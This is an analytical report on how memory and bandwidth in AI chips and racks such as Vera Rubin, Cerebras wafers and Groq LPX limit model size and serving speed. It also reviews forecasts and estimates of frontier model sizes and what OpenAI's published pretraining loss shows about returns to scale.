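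The KV cache limits how many requests can run at once, because each request needs space on all 24 full-attention wafers. Chieng assumes requests of 256,000 tokens and an 8-bit cache. K3's published cache size implies about 512 numbers per token in each full-attention layer, if each number takes 16 bits. At 8 bits, a request would take 0.13 gigabytes per wafer, so about 210 requests would fit. A GB300 rack has enough memory for about 5,900 such requests, though each would run far more slowly.

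Chieng calls the layout an illustrative example, and the advertised speed is the seller's own figure. Scaled in proportion, the 30-trillion-parameter model would need about 630 wafers. Each layer would probably be too large for one wafer, so Cerebras would have to split it across several and exchange data between them within the layer.

### Groq chips beside Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform includes the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips based on designs from Groq, another maker of fast inference chips. Each rack has 256 chips with 500 megabytes of SRAM each, according to Nvidia, or 128 gigabytes in all. K3's weights alone would fill nearly 12 racks, and the weights of the 30-trillion-parameter model would fill about 125. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* also notes that trillion-parameter models need several racks.

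Nvidia describes three ways to divide inference between Rubin and Groq chips. Rubin chips can do the prefill and leave all decoding to the Groq chips, which then have to hold both weights and caches. Rubin can instead keep the caches and compute attention, while the Groq chips run the experts. The caches then don't take up SRAM needed for weights, as they do on Cerebras wafers, but the experts make up most of the model and still have to fit. The third option, which is the most practical for a very large model, is to hold that model on Rubin and use the Groq chips only to run a small draft model for speculative decoding.

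Nvidia says the Groq racks went into full production in August 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, measured 3,431 tokens per second on a system in Nvidia's own data centre, running Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. That model is about a ninetieth the size of K3. Nvidia's figures for a 2-trillion-parameter model are projections.

Ordinary chips can also serve models faster than they usually do. A B200 server has enough bandwidth to give one user of GLM-5 about 1,500 tokens per second at 8 bits, but SemiAnalysis' best result with conventional software was 114. TileRT, a program that removes most of the pauses between operations, reached 340 on a single server, though it can serve only one request at a time.

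### What Nvidia's thirtyfold gain measures

*More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), posted on Nvidia's blog in November, reported that HBM per chip rose by about 3 per cent from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin, while agent throughput per dollar rose by up to 30 times. The memory figure is right, but each chip's memory bandwidth also rose 2.4 times. Nvidia's technical post from the same day gives the thirtyfold gain per megawatt, not per dollar. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), published in August, reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token.

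Nvidia measured this itself, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the AgentX benchmark, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result in August. Nvidia says the thirtyfold figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user. At that speed, without speculative decoding, a rack has 6.25 milliseconds per step. After reading the weights, a Vera Rubin rack has time to read about 2.9 times as much cache as a GB300 rack. Memory alone accounts for roughly a threefold gain per rack, and less per megawatt because the new rack uses more power. The remaining tenfold gain must come from faster arithmetic, faster links, better software or a weak result for the older rack.

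Ibarra and colleagues show how a weak baseline can inflate such a ratio. They compared results that the cloud company CoreWeave had published for a pre-production Rubin rack with SemiAnalysis' own GB300 measurements, both on the older DeepSeek-R1 model. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as much as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second per user, four times as much at around 200 and 5.4 times as much at 300. They attribute the last figure to the GB300 rack being at the limit of its capability. They had not verified CoreWeave's data.

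Nvidia (2026) reports a later comparison using K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark of coding and office tasks run by the industry group MLCommons. With 1,024 requests at once, 32 Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens per second, or about 50 for each user. With 48 requests, 48 GB300 chips produced 2,210, or about 56 for each user. Rubin's output was 11 times as high per kilowatt and 28 times as high per chip. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result was still provisional.

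The GB300 run served far fewer requests than the hardware should allow. If memory were the only limit and each request used 100,000 tokens, those 48 chips could serve about 2,200 requests at that speed, and the 32 Rubin chips about 3,200. Prefill and communication lower both limits, but the Rubin run reached a third of its memory limit and the GB300 run only 2 per cent. Better software for GB300 could probably close much of the gap.

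For the much larger 30-trillion-parameter model, the gain from using a Vera Rubin rack instead of a GB300 rack depends almost entirely on the speed users want. Without speculative decoding, the GB300 rack is too slow to serve the model at 50 tokens per second, while the Vera Rubin rack is fast enough. At 30 tokens per second with MXFP4 weights, memory would allow about 1,300 requests on the GB300 rack and 1,900 on the Vera Rubin rack. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour and a GB300 chip $2.36, so throughput per dollar would hardly improve at this speed.

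Elmeleegy also argues that extra HBM capacity stops helping once bandwidth becomes the limit. This is true at high speeds, but a company that is short of HBM has an interest in making that argument. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput on a GB300 rack as on a GB200 rack for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The GB300 has 50 per cent more HBM and the same memory bandwidth, although it also does 4-bit arithmetic faster.

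### Capacity, bandwidth or neither

| Remedy | Eases capacity | Eases bandwidth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per weight | Yes | Yes | Some accuracy |
| Latent or linear attention | Yes, for caches | Yes, for caches | New training; possible loss of detail |
| Sparse attention alone | No | Yes, for caches | New training; an indexer to run |
| Split serving | No | No | A second copy of the weights |
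| Offloading | Yes, for idle caches | No | Delay and ordinary memory |
| Speculative decoding | No | Yes | Extra arithmetic |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | A weaker model |
| SRAM chips | No | Yes | Many more chips |

The cache remedies let a machine serve more users, but they barely change the largest model it can hold. At 80 tokens per second, a Vera Rubin rack can read at most 33 trillion parameters in MXFP4 per step, which leaves no time to read caches. Speculative decoding could raise this limit to about 39 trillion, at which point the weights fill the rack's HBM. The 3-bit format would raise the capacity limit to 53 trillion, if the model still works well enough at 3 bits.

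## What released models show about size

In theory, a Vera Rubin rack can serve a model with 30 trillion total parameters at 80 tokens per second with 4-bit weights. In late 2025, Nesov expected Nvidia's customers to wait until late 2028 or 2029 for hardware that could do this. Models released since then provide some check on the forecast, although the companies with the biggest training budgets keep their models' sizes secret.

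### Nesov's forecast and its revisions

In *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025), Nesov argued that the feasible size of a model grows in proportion to the HBM in one scale-up domain. The Nvidia racks due in 2026 had roughly ten times the memory of the eight-chip servers that OpenAI probably still used most, so Nesov expected models with ten times as many total parameters in 2026.

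By the end of 2025, Nesov had also estimated when companies could serve models with 30 trillion parameters to many users. Google could do so with its Ironwood chips from late 2026 or early 2027. Nvidia's customers would have to wait for Rubin Ultra racks in 2027 and then spend a year or more installing enough of them.

Gavin Leech's review of 2025 first summarised this as a delay for models with 30 trillion active parameters. Nesov corrected this in a comment to 30 trillion total parameters. With one parameter in eight active, a model with 30 trillion active parameters would have 240 trillion in total.

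In mid-2026, *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* revised the dates substantially. It assumes that 4-bit weights fill half of each rack's HBM and that speculative decoding yields three tokens per step. At 80 tokens per second, each step can then last 37.5 milliseconds instead of 12.5, which is long enough for a request to pass through several racks in turn.

Let T be the time a rack needs to read all its HBM. A request that passes through N racks waits for the weights in each of them, which takes NT/2. Each rack works on only one Nth of the requests at a time, so reading caches adds just T/2 over the whole journey. The condition is therefore

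(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

For Vera Rubin, Nesov used 13 milliseconds for T, which allows four racks and 83 trillion parameters. The table gives Nesov's estimates for each year, based on the assumption that one parameter in 8 is active until 2027 and one in 30 in 2028.

| Year of model | Training compute (FLOP) | Total parameters the budget favours | Limit from Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
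| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

On these figures, 30-trillion-parameter models become practical on Nvidia hardware in 2027, at least a year earlier than Nesov had said. Memory severely limited models only in 2024.

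The size limit depends heavily on the assumed threefold gain from speculative decoding, which is optimistic for large batches. Because Nvidia lowered Vera Rubin's bandwidth, T is about 14.8 milliseconds, and four racks only just meet the condition. With two tokens per step instead of three, the limit drops to two racks and 41 trillion parameters, which is still enough for the 2027 model. With one token per step, even a single full rack is too slow.

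### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In April it launched GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. It did so in July, less than five months after the model's release. Subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan could still use GPT-4.5 at the end of the year.

The model went against the trend toward smaller models at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded what AI companies had planned for. They responded by training smaller models on more text, which let them increase training compute without making the models larger.

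OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size. Nesov's estimate of 7.2 trillion total parameters, 0.9 trillion of them active, assumes the 2025 training budget in the table. An earlier guess of 6 trillion total had even weaker evidence behind it. It was based on xAI's plan to compete with OpenAI using a model of that size, because Nesov thought xAI might have found out how large GPT-4.5 was.

If the larger estimate is right, the model was very awkward to serve. Its weights take up 3.6 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and an H100 server reads 27 terabytes per second from memory. A chain of these servers would need at least 133 milliseconds per step, so it could generate at most 22 tokens per second, even with the threefold gain from speculative decoding. Nesov calculates a maximum of 44 tokens per second on B200 servers, which were only beginning to arrive.

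OpenAI's statements support the explanation that GPT-4.5 cost too much to serve. At launch, chief executive Sam Altman called the model "a giant, expensive model" and said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, so its highest-paying subscribers got access first. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's withdrawal, it said that GPT-4.1 performed as well as GPT-4.5 or better on many tasks, at much lower cost and with lower latency.

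Another explanation is that GPT-4.5 never had the reinforcement learning (RL) that made OpenAI's smaller reasoning models good at mathematics and programming. Nesov connects this to memory, because rollouts from such a large model would have been too slow on the old servers. In late 2025 Nesov expected a version with much more RL to appear soon, since OpenAI was getting larger racks. It had not appeared by mid-2026, and Nesov could not say why. One rumour was that the original training run had gone wrong. Slow hardware explains why OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 more RL in early 2025, but does not explain the absence of such a version in 2026 well.

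A third possibility is that larger pretrained models had stopped being worth the money, even if they were better than small ones. This would follow if post-training was as much better value as Leech's review estimated. GPT-4.5's failure doesn't distinguish this from the cost explanation, because hardly any improvement would have justified an input price more than 37 times GPT-4.1's.

Prices since then suggest that serving cost was a large part of the problem. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has about 10 trillion parameters, more than GPT-4.5. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for it, less than a seventh of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. If both size estimates are roughly right, a company can now sell a larger model for far less.

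### Sizes that developers have published

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish total and active parameter counts. The table starts with DeepSeek-V3 and draws mainly on SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*. The figures for Kimi K2 come from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
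| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 23 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 19 |
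| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion memory | 16 billion | 35 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 19 |

Every model in the table except K3 has fewer than 50 billion active parameters. The largest total parameter count has grown about fourfold since DeepSeek-V3, while memory per domain has grown about thirtyfold from the H100 server to the GB300 rack. At 4 bits per weight, every model except K3 would fit on an eight-chip B200 server with room for caches. Most developers have therefore sized their models for small servers, even though larger domains are now on sale.

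K3 is the exception. According to the cloud provider Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends running it on a large domain because inference is more efficient there. This is the best public evidence that a developer has used the new racks to sell a larger model, although K3's weights fill only a small part of a rack's memory.

Training compute probably explains much of the gap. The published parameter and token counts imply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2, 7 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5 and 10²⁵ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last figure is a fiftieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest American companies could probably use in 2024. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

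Nesov thinks Chinese developers choose sparse models because they lack the compute to train more active parameters or can't afford to serve them, and that they then add inactive parameters until the total reaches the trillion or so that small servers can hold. The developers of South Korea's A.X K2 made the same choice, raising the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The table fits this account well, but it can't show what a company with fifty times the compute would do.

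Some newer designs also make total parameter count a less reliable guide to how much HBM a model needs. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash has a separate memory of 196 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a 51-billion-parameter table indexed by short sequences of tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. If a server can determine in advance which entries it will need, it could fetch them from ordinary memory, so tables like these might let total parameters grow without more HBM.

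### Inferring a hidden size

Outsiders estimate the size of closed models from their speed, price, hardware or knowledge. They can test the speed method on K3 because its size is public. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives K3's output speed as 62 tokens per second, or 16 milliseconds per token.

An outsider who knew only that speed might estimate that the model had anywhere from about 0.5 to 9.3 trillion parameters. The real figure is 2.8 trillion. The highest estimate assumes that Moonshot used a GB300 rack, which can read 9.3 terabytes in 16 milliseconds, and that half of that data was weights at 4 bits each. The same reasoning for an eight-chip B200 server gives 1 trillion. With 8-bit weights, both estimates would be half as large. Speculative decoding would widen the range further, because one step could produce several tokens.

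Active parameters are hard to guess even when the total is known. The same article estimated that K3 had 50 billion before Moonshot published the real figure of 104 billion. Multiplying K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters by the share of experts in use, 16 out of 896, gives exactly 50 billion, so the estimate probably left out attention and the other parts that every token uses.

Price is an even weaker clue to a model's size, as Mythos 5 shows. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB300 chip costs $2.36 an hour. At that price, a chip running at 40 per cent of its 8-bit speed would perform 10¹⁸ FLOPs for about 33 cents. If Anthropic's margin were 70 per cent, it would have $3 of its $10 price per million tokens left for costs. That would be enough for 4.6 trillion active parameters, at two FLOPs per parameter per token.

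But K3's arithmetic costs only about 7 cents per million input tokens by the same calculation, and Moonshot charges $3. If Anthropic charged the same multiple of its arithmetic costs, Mythos 5 would have only about 350 billion active parameters. With sparsity ratios between 8 and 27, the total could be from 3 trillion to more than 120 trillion. Nesov's estimate of 10 trillion is within this range, but it comes from an assumed training budget, not from the price. The price is consistent with the estimate, since Mythos 5 costs twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6 and Nesov thinks Mythos 5 has at most twice as many active parameters.

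Outsiders can estimate a model's size somewhat more tightly when they know which machines the company uses. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 ran mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. If 8-bit weights fill half of a Trainium 2 domain's 6 terabytes of memory, the model has 3 trillion parameters, the middle of Nesov's range of 2 to 4 trillion for Opus 4. Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report, which is consistent with that range but doesn't narrow it much. The same approach gave 1 to 2 trillion for Grok 4, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put it at 3 trillion.

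A more direct method tests how many obscure facts a model knows, since each fact takes up some space in the weights. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions of increasing difficulty, such as what year a little-known Taiwanese university opened. In a line fitted to the scores of 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did. Li then used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of closed models, with a 90 per cent range of about threefold in either direction.

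Small choices in method can change these estimates several-fold. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that, contrary to the paper's description, the code raised small models' negative scores to zero. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they regard as a sign that the method is fragile, not as a better estimate. Li's revised version, with different scoring and fewer ambiguous questions, gives 4.7 trillion.

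The line was also fitted with only two models above a trillion parameters, so most estimates for the largest closed models are extrapolations. Refusals distort the estimates too. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, compared with 892 billion for Opus 4.5, mainly because the newer model declines to answer more often. Li treats such figures as lower bounds.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Li's 90 per cent range | Other estimate or statement |
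|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | – | 7 trillion (Nesov) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion | 3 to 5 trillion (Nesov) |
| Grok 4 | $3 | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion | 3 trillion (Musk) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion | 2 to 4 trillion for Opus 4 (Nesov) |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.5 to 15 trillion | 1.5 trillion (Benjamin and Lawrence) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $10 | 1.1 to 11 trillion for Fable 5, a related model | 10 trillion (Nesov) |
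| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | – | – |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's prices but not its size, and Google has not published a size for Gemini 4 either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page compares the model's input price of $10 with a median of $2 for comparable models. This price difference does not imply a similar difference in size, since Gemini 2.5 Pro may well be bigger than K3 despite costing less than half as much.

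### Staged releases and announced sizes

A company without enough memory to serve a large model widely might release it slowly or to few customers. OpenAI gave this reason for the staged release of GPT-4.5. Companies gave other reasons for the staged releases of 2026. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In August, according to press reports collected in *GPT 6*, OpenAI made Astra's release conditional on new safeguards. Franzen reports that Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and governments.

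These releases are therefore not evidence of a memory shortage. They don't rule one out either, because a company can release a model and still ration it through prices or usage limits, as Nesov had expected OpenAI to do until it had enough racks.

Musk announced that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and has also mentioned a 10-trillion-parameter run. Nesov expected xAI to serve the 6-trillion model from early 2026 because xAI had fewer users than OpenAI. But Li's table of major closed models, which includes releases from June 2026, doesn't list Grok 5. It lists Grok-4.20, which Li estimates at 0.2 to 2.2 trillion parameters. The 6-trillion model apparently missed its date, and a run in progress shows only that xAI could train a model of that size, not that it could serve one.

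### The forecast in December 2026

Nesov was probably right that OpenAI could serve a much larger model during 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 models answered 68 to 72 per cent of Li's questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 83 per cent. Li interprets this as a real increase in size. Comparing models from one company avoids some of the problems with estimating absolute size, although a change in refusal rate could still explain part of the jump in score. K3 also supports the general idea that larger domains make it possible to sell larger models.

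The expected tenfold growth in 2026 looks too high. Moonshot's largest model grew 2.8 times between K2 and K3. By Nesov's own estimates, Anthropic's models grew from about 3 trillion parameters with Opus 4 to 10 trillion with Mythos 5. Li's central estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of little more than two, though OpenAI's growth might have been closer to tenfold if GPT-5 had only 1 trillion parameters.

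The original date for Nvidia hardware has held up worst. Nesov now expects 30-trillion-parameter models in 2027 on ordinary Vera Rubin racks, without the Rubin Ultra racks that the first forecast required. The calculations for 4-bit weights support the change. No company has said that it serves a model this large on Nvidia hardware, so the case against the original date does not yet include a released model.

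The claim about Ironwood covers late 2026 to early 2027, so it is too early to judge. In late 2025 Nesov thought Gemini 4 might have tens of trillions of parameters, but nobody outside Google can check. The absence of a 30-trillion-parameter model would be weak evidence against the claim, because the revised forecast puts the optimal size for a 2026 training budget at only 10 trillion. Google might have the memory for a larger model but no reason to train one.

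The forecast of a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 depends on Kyber racks with 110 terabytes each. If Nvidia settles on 256 gigabytes per Rubin Ultra chip, Nesov's condition would allow a pipeline of seven or eight racks. With 144 chips per rack, the pipeline could serve about 260 to 290 trillion parameters, slightly more than the forecast requires. With 72 chips per rack, it could serve only 130 to 150 trillion, so memory would again limit model size in 2028, when Nesov expects it to stop being a constraint.

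## What pretraining loss shows about returns to scale

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret, but late in 2026 both published the pretraining loss of their base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but have had no reinforcement learning (RL). These figures show more directly whether larger pretraining runs still improve models. If they had stopped helping, the loss would have levelled off for good. OpenAI's loss levelled off for almost three years, then fell sharply in 2026.

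### Why the loss should fall more and more slowly

Scaling laws often relate loss to compute alone:

L = E + kC^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. Researchers find k and a by fitting the formula to experimental results. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because text is never fully predictable. For example, one programmer may write "total" where another writes "sum" for the same quantity, so even a perfect model can only estimate how likely each word is.

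The exponent a is small. Parameters and text each grow with roughly the square root of compute at the compute-optimal size, so if both exponents in the earlier loss formula are 0.3, a is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 29 per cent of the loss above the floor. The table assumes a floor of 0.5 and a starting loss of 1.

| Training compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
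|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.751 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 0.677 | 0.073 |

The first drop of 0.146 in loss takes ten times the compute. A second drop of the same size would require multiplying that compute by 35, and a third would require multiplying the new total by more than 3,000.

A company whose compute grows fourfold every year would see its loss fall by 0.094 in the first year, 0.076 in the second and only 0.041 in the fifth. In general, the loss falls at a yearly rate of

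a × g × (L − E)

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of compute. If g stays the same, the fall slows down as L approaches E. For the loss to start falling seven times faster, g has to rise more than sevenfold, or the company has to find improvements that have the same effect as extra compute.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November 2026, along with a proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

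*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these must be log-perplexities. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the correct next token an average probability of about 37 per cent (a geometric mean), and the newest models give it at least 45 per cent.

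The loss fell very unevenly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. It was much lower by GPT-6.2 Astra, and lower still for an unreleased internal model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses over time. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. That is a fall of about 0.07 over the first period of a little more than three years, and about 0.12 over the nine months to November. Together these match the reported fall from 0.99 to 0.80 and imply a loss of about 0.92 in February 2026.

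The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the line from 2023 to 2025 was nearly flat. A fit that started with GPT-4 would give a higher ratio. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on the fitting method.

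Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5's loss was similar to GPT-5.5's, so OpenAI had already reached that level in February 2025 with a model that was too expensive to keep selling. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models down to GPT-4.5's level. A chart of the lowest loss OpenAI had reached at each date would show a drop in early 2025, a pause of at least a year and then another drop.

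### Whether the break is a measurement error

Toby Ord, the philosopher who made the 2025 argument about RL, has suggested that the graph's shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, whose vocabulary has about twice as many tokens. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.

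Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If the new tokenizer cuts the file into 280 tokens and the total stays at 270, the average rises to 0.96. This increase of 0.06 is nearly as large as the entire fall before 2026 on METR's line. If the losses weren't corrected for the new tokenizer, the change could therefore have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the loss before 2026 look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again and the new one produced shorter tokens.

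OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. The small sample affects the level of the loss more than the differences between models, because an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a loss that kept falling over several models. But a small sample from one company's codebase may not represent text in general.

Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured loss for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The test texts were code, web pages and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov corrected for differences between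 tokenizers.

Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main result changed little with the kind of text used. However, each kind combined three datasets, and results from the individual datasets did not always agree as closely. OpenAI's test uses a single source of code, so it may be less reliable than Ivanov's combined measures. These problems make the exact size of the 2026 fall doubtful, but they are not good reasons to dismiss it.

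### Larger training runs

The simplest explanation for the fall in loss is that OpenAI used much more compute. The increase needed depends on the loss floor, which is unknown for OpenAI's code. The table uses a = 0.15 and losses of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.80 at the three dates. Effective compute includes improvements in method, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss counts as doubling effective compute.

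| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, late 2022 to February 2026 | Growth from February to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 6 times | 190 times |

Nesov estimates that the largest training budgets grew about 6.5 times between 2024 and 2026. If OpenAI was still using base models from a 2024 budget at the end of 2025 and then moved straight to a 2026 budget, the loss would fall by about 0.10 with a floor of 0.5, which is most of the observed 0.12. With a floor of 0.7, it would fall by only 0.05, and OpenAI would also have needed much better methods to explain the rest.

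The figures for the earlier period are surprisingly low. Even the highest, sixfold growth over more than three years, is less than Nesov's estimate of budget growth between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI evidently did not use its growing budget to lower the loss of its main models during the earlier period.

GPT-5.5's higher score on Li's test of obscure facts suggests that it was a bigger model, so a larger training run probably explains part of the fall in loss. But the loss had already begun to fall with GPT-5.3, before that jump in size, and this earlier improvement may have come from better data or methods.

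### Data and algorithms

OpenAI could also have lowered its loss without a larger training run. Raschka expects some future gains to come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Including more code could quickly lower the loss on OpenAI's test, because the test consists of code.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and a public recipe for building and training a model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and included changes in architecture, optimisers and training schedules. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

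Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare the models by loss, because models have lower loss on text similar to their training data. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmark results were noisier than loss, so they repeated some runs with different random starting points.

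At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent: a simple sum of their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

By Nesov's estimate, a 2026 training run is about 130 million times larger than these experiments, and the balance between data and models could be very different at that scale. Patel and Han think careful filtering helps small models most because those models have little capacity to spare, while larger ones can learn from much rougher text.

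The experiment also could not show the full value of having more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, has about 9 billion tokens, which is enough for a single pass. A frontier model needs thousands of times as much text, so the size of the newer collections would matter a great deal.

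Small experiments probably understate progress in model design too. Patel and Han argue that this progress helped mainly by making very large runs possible. Mixture-of-experts designs, more stable training and faster attention software removed obstacles that hardly affect a model with 290 million parameters. Their results show that better data can replace a lot of compute, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 should not be applied to frontier models. They also did not test synthetic text, which the large companies use widely.

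### AI help and a backlog of research

AI systems may have helped researchers find improvements faster. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that work on training data suits automated researchers because they can try different data and measure the results.

Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that METR found the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in training compute had not sped up over the same period. METR also thought that other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

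This finding is about a capability score, and it has another possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's later acceleration might therefore be the same benefit from large-scale RL, about a year after OpenAI got it. RL can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, though, because OpenAI measured that loss on its base models.

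The timing also makes it less likely that AI help started the fall. By outside estimates, a large training run takes three or four months, so by late 2025 OpenAI must have settled most of the design for a model that was ready in March 2026. AI help is a more plausible explanation for later models.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) prefers an explanation based on OpenAI's recent history. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then began to use computing capacity it could not use before.

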